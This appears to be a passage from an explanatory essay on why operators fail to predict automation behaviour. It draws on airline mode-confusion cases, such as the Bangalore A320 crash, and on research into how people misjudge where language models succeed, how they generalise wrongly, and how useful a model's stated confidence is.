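The pilots were often unaware of these gaps. They could fly for years using a few familiar modes, and the situations that exposed the gaps were rare. "I never knew that I did not know this", one said afterwards. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) describes a later simulation on the more advanced Airbus A320, in which surprises still happened and pilots appeared to have more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all.

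### How a crew loses track of the mode

*Mode confusion* happens when a crew believes the automation is in a mode it is not in, or does not fully understand what the automation does in a certain mode, according to a definition quoted by Rosenkrans (2008). It can happen without a software fault.

In February 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, killing 92 people. Sarter and Woods explain how mode confusion contributed:

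1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude that the crew had set, and the system switched itself to a mode for levelling off.
2. The pilot set a lower altitude. Normally, the pilot also has to pull a knob to start this kind of descent. In the levelling-off mode, however, setting a lower altitude was enough to start a mode called *open descent*.
3. In open descent, the engines go to idle and the system controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. To keep up the chosen speed without power, it had to descend very steeply. This mode also ignores altitude limits programmed earlier.
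4. The pilot was apparently unaware of being so close to the set altitude. With no reason to expect a new mode, the pilot may not have checked the display that showed it.
5. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The same action had different effects depending on a mode the system had chosen by itself. An engineer with the mode rules could have predicted the result exactly. To do the same, the crew needed to remember the rule, know the current mode and notice the altitude, all during a busy approach.

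Another design on a modern airliner used the same display whether pilots entered a vertical speed or an angle of descent, so 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend four times as fast as intended.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediate instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them weak feedback. Crews usually noticed a problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, and by then they might have little time to recover.

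### Predicting where a language model will succeed

Users of a language model see how it answers some questions and have to guess which others it will answer correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses about questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then revised their estimate.

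The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. They used these predictions to estimate how much people would trust eight real models on particular questions, and compared these estimates with the models' answers.

GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for users willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right. For users who required 99%, the score penalised misplaced trust much more heavily, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. That gap is small, and the scores use an estimate of people's trust based on their answers. Still, the result shows how a better model can be riskier to use, because its good answers lead people to trust it on other questions where they shouldn't.

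Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. If users give the weaker model only arithmetic, it is always right. If they assume the stronger model can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of each kind of question, it is wrong a third of the time.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined whether models at least become dependable on easy questions. They tested 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks, with 15 wordings of each request. They also asked people how difficult the questions seemed.

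Models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, so human intuition was a useful guide on average. But models made some mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly in any of the five areas. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

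Newer models are much more accurate, so these error rates are out of date. But the questions they answer correctly still do not closely match the ones people find easy. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares 21 models with students on examination questions. Of the third of questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Someone who expects these models to struggle where people do would therefore underestimate them on many hard questions.

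### Why people generalise wrongly

People expect anyone who can do something hard to be able to do easier things of the same kind. This expectation works well for people, because a student usually learns basic calculus before advanced calculus. A language model doesn't learn from text in such an order, so its success on a hard question is weaker evidence that it can answer an easy one.

*Human Learning about AI* (2024) calls this habit "human projection". In its laboratory experiments, ChatGPT's performance on math tasks did not correlate with how hard people found them, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict it. Their mistaken beliefs persisted after many observations. When the researchers made the AI seem less human, fewer people used it where they should not have.

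*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants made a related mistake, expecting an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others even after seeing evidence against this. According to research cited in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people also tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, when its success may vary from one request to the next.

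However, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that failures on easy tasks do not necessarily deter people from using an AI tool. Each of the 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

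The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The bids measure willingness to rely on the tool, not ability to predict which diagrams the tool would fail on.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that the important thing is for users to see a tool's pattern of failures clearly, which they can do even if the tool does not resemble a person. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it does.

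Users of AI agents get little help in seeing such a pattern. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that first-time users learned what an agent could do from its results, because it gave few clear signs in advance. Some hesitated to send a request in case the agent did too much, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". The pilots Woods and Sarter studied also learned what their automation was doing mainly by watching the results.

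### What a manual can teach

Operators of specified software had an advantage, because trainers could explain the rules to them. The autothrottle rule, for example, is that below 64 knots pilots must disconnect the autothrottle before pulling the throttles back. A pilot who remembers this can avoid the problem in every aircraft with the same system. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* adds that pilots need to know where the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are, and to keep track of these during the flight, but do not need to know the underlying engineering.

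The simulator study offers some evidence that pilots can learn such rules. All six new pilots had difficulty using the most automated method to follow a given course away from a radio beacon, compared with half of the 14 experienced pilots. Five of the six forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a target, compared with two of the 14. The researchers did not teach pilots a missing rule and retest them, but the rules would have allowed it.

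The opposing argument is that operators rarely received this teaching. Most of the pilots in the simulator had completed the airline's training and flown the aircraft for hundreds of hours, but 16 of the 20 still missed the autothrottle step. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach the systems fully. The training covered a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on ordinary flights.

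A manual also describes what the designers intended, so it leaves out faults they do not know about. The Therac-25's operators could not have learned from its manual that typing quickly was dangerous, because the manufacturer did not know. Manuals can still prevent mode confusion, because in those cases the automation is following its rules.

Software updates can make operators' correct knowledge out of date. Sarter and Woods received 54 reports of the flight computer rejecting pilots' entries. The airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software, so an entry that worked in one aircraft could fail in another. This often happened when pilots were short of time, and some flew through altitudes where they should have levelled off.

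### Whether a model's weak spots stay the same

When engineers change an autopilot's rules, they can list the changes, and trainers can teach them to pilots. Retraining a language model can change any of its answers, so its developers have no such list. After an update, a user may keep avoiding a task that the new version does well, such as solving anagrams, or keep trusting the model on a task it now does worse. Users who can stay on one version avoid this problem for as long as the developer offers it.

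Weak spots can also be too narrow to describe. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance varied greatly between tasks based on the same data set. A model that predicts one fact about a group of people well may predict another badly, so teaching that it is "good with survey data" would be misleading.

Even an unchanged model may fail in different places on different runs. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on work that supports medical examinations. Several models made no errors whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. Users of such a model can learn how often it fails, but they can't predict which attempt will fail.

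Some limits are stable enough to teach. A chatbot that cannot search the web will not know about events after its training data ends, whatever the user asks. Trainers could also teach drivers the learned cruise controller's gap rule, which drivers can rely on as long as engineers prove it again after each retraining.

How well an operator can foresee failures depends on the task as well as the type of component. The makers of the hand-written ARGO pedestrian detector could have told drivers the distances at which it worked, but they could not have listed the people it would miss within that range. Its program would at least have stayed the same until somebody changed it, and would have given the same result for the same image every time.

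### Stated confidence as a warning

Even if nobody can describe in advance where a model will fail, the model might warn the user each time it is likely to be wrong, most simply by declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions, while larger models trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers much more often. On difficult questions, people who checked the answers often missed these errors.

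A model can also give a confidence score with each answer. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right and gives every answer a score of 90%. The scores are accurate on average, but they don't help the user find the 100 wrong answers. Now suppose it gives 800 answers a score of 99% and the other 200 a score of 54%, and both scores are accurate. The user can expect 8 errors in the first group and 92 in the second, so checking only the 200 would find about 92 of the 100 errors.

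Models have not been good at predicting their own failures. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports that most models scored about 0.55 at predicting their own errors, little better than guessing. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that a model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable predictor of its success. The probabilities models gave in their answers were often consistently too high or too low. Engineers can correct a consistent error if they have enough past results, but users see too few cases to do this. The newest agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests stated their confidence more accurately than older ones, so a model's stated confidence may become a more useful warning.

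Bainbridge pointed out that whenever an alarm system replaces a human monitor, somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Engineers can reduce the risk by making the alarm independent of the component it monitors. In a car with the learned cruise controller, a separate radar could sound an alarm whenever the gap falls below the required distance. But a language model's stated confidence comes from the same weights as its answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong may also make the stated confidence high.
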